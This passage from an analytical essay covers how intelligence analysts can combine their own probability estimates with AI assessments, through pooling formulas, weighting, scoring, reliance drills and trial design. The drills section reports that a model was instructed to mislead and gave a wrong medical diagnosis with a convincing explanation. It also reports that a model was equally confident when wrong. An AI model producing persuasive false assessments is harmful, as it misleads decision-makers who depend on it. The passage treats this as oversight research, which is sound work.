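The result is lower than 86 per cent because averaging treats the AI as a second judge of the same evidence. It counts as "likely" on ODNI's scale. She should report how much the result depends on the order. Her own figure already discounts the order, so if it turned out to be fake, she would combine 40 with the AI's 60 and get 50.

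Forecasters disagree about the best formula. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, which would give 65 per cent here. The choice matters most when one judge is extremely confident. If the AI had said 99.9 per cent, the log-odds method would give 96 per cent and the plain average 70. An agency that uses the log-odds method should probably cap the AI's figure, perhaps at 95 per cent, until the AI's record justifies a higher one.

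Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that when forecasters hold different information, a weighted average of their forecasts is generally too close to the middle. One formula in software from the Forecasting Research Institute corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor that is about 1.29 for two forecasts, which would raise 71 per cent to 76. That would be a mistake here because the analyst and the AI read the same reports, so the correction would partly bring back the double counting that she avoided in the second step.

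Equal weights are a sensible start when nobody knows which judge is better. The table shows the effect of changing them.

| Weight on the AI | Combined probability of the north |
|---|---|
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 82% |

The right weights depend on how accurate each judge has been and how far their errors overlap. Suppose the analyst's average squared error on past questions is 0.20 and the AI's is 0.16. Multiplying their two errors on each question and averaging the results gives 0.14. For a plain average of probabilities, the best weight on the AI is then

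(0.20 − 0.14)/(0.20 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.14) = 0.75.

The combination has an average squared error of 0.155, slightly better than the AI's 0.16. With equal weights the error would be 0.16, so consulting the analyst would have gained nothing. If the analyst's and the AI's errors overlapped so much that their average product was also 0.16, the best weight on the AI would be 100 per cent.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the best language model's squared error was 25 per cent higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining four models with those forecasts reduced the error by 3.35 per cent. The method learned its weights from 4,974 questions with known answers. A later test on 1,173 questions also showed a gain, but it could have been due to chance. The models' past record was a moderately good guide to when they would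 beat the existing forecast, but their stated confidence was no better than chance. An AI's stated confidence is therefore not a good reason to give its assessment more weight.

Combining human and AI answers may add almost nothing when the AI is much stronger. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues chose between people's answers and GPT-5-mini's according to how confident each was. Accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, partly because the AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9 per cent of the questions.

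A fixed rule also stops the analyst from choosing her weights after seeing which answer they favour. Without such a rule, participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave AI advice an estimated weight of 0.55 to 0.65 when they revised their forecasts. That is close to equal weighting on average, but the estimates were imprecise.

### Scoring the outcome

If the attack comes from the north, the squared error is 0.36 for the analyst, 0.01 for the AI and 0.08 for the combined figure. If it comes from the south, the errors are 0.16, 0.81 and 0.50. One outcome is far too little data to set the weights. Tiwari and colleagues' method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has data from 150 resolved questions.

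Pooling results across an office or running the AI on old cases would help to reach that number. But a model may have learned during training how an old case ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI matches the best human forecasters, because those claims rest on questions whose answers were already known. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ended, but still could not rule out leaks completely.

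### Which questions deserve the full procedure

Suppose the seven steps take 12 hours of staff time and an office receives 100 AI assessments a month. Applying the steps to every assessment would take 1,200 hours a month, the full-time work of about eight analysts. For most assessments, the analyst could just record a probability and look through the list of reports, which might take a few minutes if she already knows the subject.

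The full procedure makes most sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the AI has little record on similar questions, or the analyst has relevant information that the AI lacks. The AI's confidence is a less dependable guide to when to use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were right 71.3 per cent of the time on the items where the AI's confidence was lowest, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI, but that AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

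Disagreement between the analyst and the AI is another useful trigger. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they differ. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, analysts are right 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, this method would be right about 79 per cent of the time and use 1.4 analysts per question on average. A majority vote of three analysts, with the third called in only to break a tie, would be right 72 per cent of the time and use about 2.5.

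The researchers tested this method on six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasts. It beat the majority vote on all six and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the method every time. The method therefore saves effort for an agency that wants a person to approve every judgement, but it does not make those judgements more accurate than the AI's.

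Running the full procedure only when the analyst and the AI disagree misses cases in which both make the same mistake. The office should therefore also run it on a few randomly chosen assessments each month. Otherwise, the AI's record would come mainly from disputed questions and would probably make the AI look less accurate than it is.

### Reliance drills

Drills could show much sooner than real outcomes whether analysts notice AI errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in AI answers, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. The organisation decides what kind of error to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm and helps those who missed the error. It can edit the AI's answer by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one demonstration, GPT-4o mini was instructed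 to mislead and attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder, with a convincing explanation.

They suggest that doctors might see a planted error in one of every thousand AI-drafted emails. In their military example, the errors appear only in training because the stakes are too high. Intelligence agencies should also limit planted errors to training, since a false assessment in a live system could reach a policymaker before anyone withdrew it. The errors also have to be believable. Ghosh and colleagues based theirs on mistakes an AI could plausibly make, such as misreading the task or generalising too far.

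Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious, push them towards unmonitored AI tools or make them trust AI too little. An experiment with 577 people provides some evidence for the last of these risks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) induced errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of an AI's diagrams, and people who saw more errors used the AI less. That is sensible if the AI really makes that many errors, but planted errors make a good system look worse than it is.

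Drills should therefore include sound assessments and count how often analysts reject them. Suppose one analyst catches 80 per cent of planted errors but also rejects 60 per cent of sound assessments, while another catches 60 per cent and rejects only 10. Trainers who counted only missed errors would send the second analyst for retraining. Peh and colleagues recommend d′, which converts both rates to a bell-curve scale and subtracts the rate of wrong rejections from the rate of caught errors. The first analyst scores about 0.6 and the second 1.5, so the second is much better at telling sound assessments from flawed ones.

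Drills remain a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the drills reduced over-reliance but lowered overall scores, the students would probably have become too suspicious of the AI.

### A decisive trial

A trial of the whole procedure would need working analysts and old or invented cases with known answers. Each case would have one AI assessment that is right and one that is wrong. Half the analysts would see each version, so that a difficult case could not be mistaken for a persuasive AI. The researchers would write the assessments in advance and randomly assign analysts to one of three groups:

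- **Procedure:** analysts see the AI assessment and follow the seven steps, with the AI's reruns prepared in advance.
- **Extra time:** analysts see the AI assessment and have just as long to reread the reports.
- **No AI:** analysts work from the reports alone.

The second group would show whether the steps do more than slow people down. The third is necessary because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people can agree with an AI without relying on it. If 60 per cent of the extra-time group gave the AI's wrong answer, but 25 per cent of analysts without AI gave it too, the AI would account for only 35 percentage points.

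Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. That wouldn't work here, because the extra-time group would have to record a first answer, which is part of the procedure being tested. The researchers should instead compare how often analysts in each group accept wrong assessments and reject right ones in their final answers.

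Suppose the procedure reduces acceptance of wrong assessments from 60 to 40 per cent. If each analyst judges one wrong assessment, the trial needs about 97 analysts per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The British ACH trial had 25 per group, and a trial of that size would detect the change less than one time in three.

Even 97 people per group would be too few to detect an important harm. If the procedure also raised the rejection of right assessments from 10 to 15 per cent, it would lower accuracy on yes-or-no questions whenever the AI was right more than 80 per cent of the time. With one right assessment per analyst, detecting that increase would take almost 700 people per group, and a trial with 97 per group would miss it more than four times in five.

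The study would need fewer analysts if each one judged more cases. If each analyst saw ten correct AI assessments and two wrong ones, about 130 people per group would be enough to detect the harm, assuming that one analyst's responses to different cases correlate only weakly (0.1). That mix is also more realistic than an AI that is wrong half the time. Twelve short cases might fit into two training days, but finding 390 analysts for the three groups would probably require recruiting in several countries. Kelly and colleagues recruited 74 from Canada and Britain for a much less demanding online survey.

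The researchers should also record which reports analysts open, and bring the analysts back six months later with new cases to see whether any benefit lasts.
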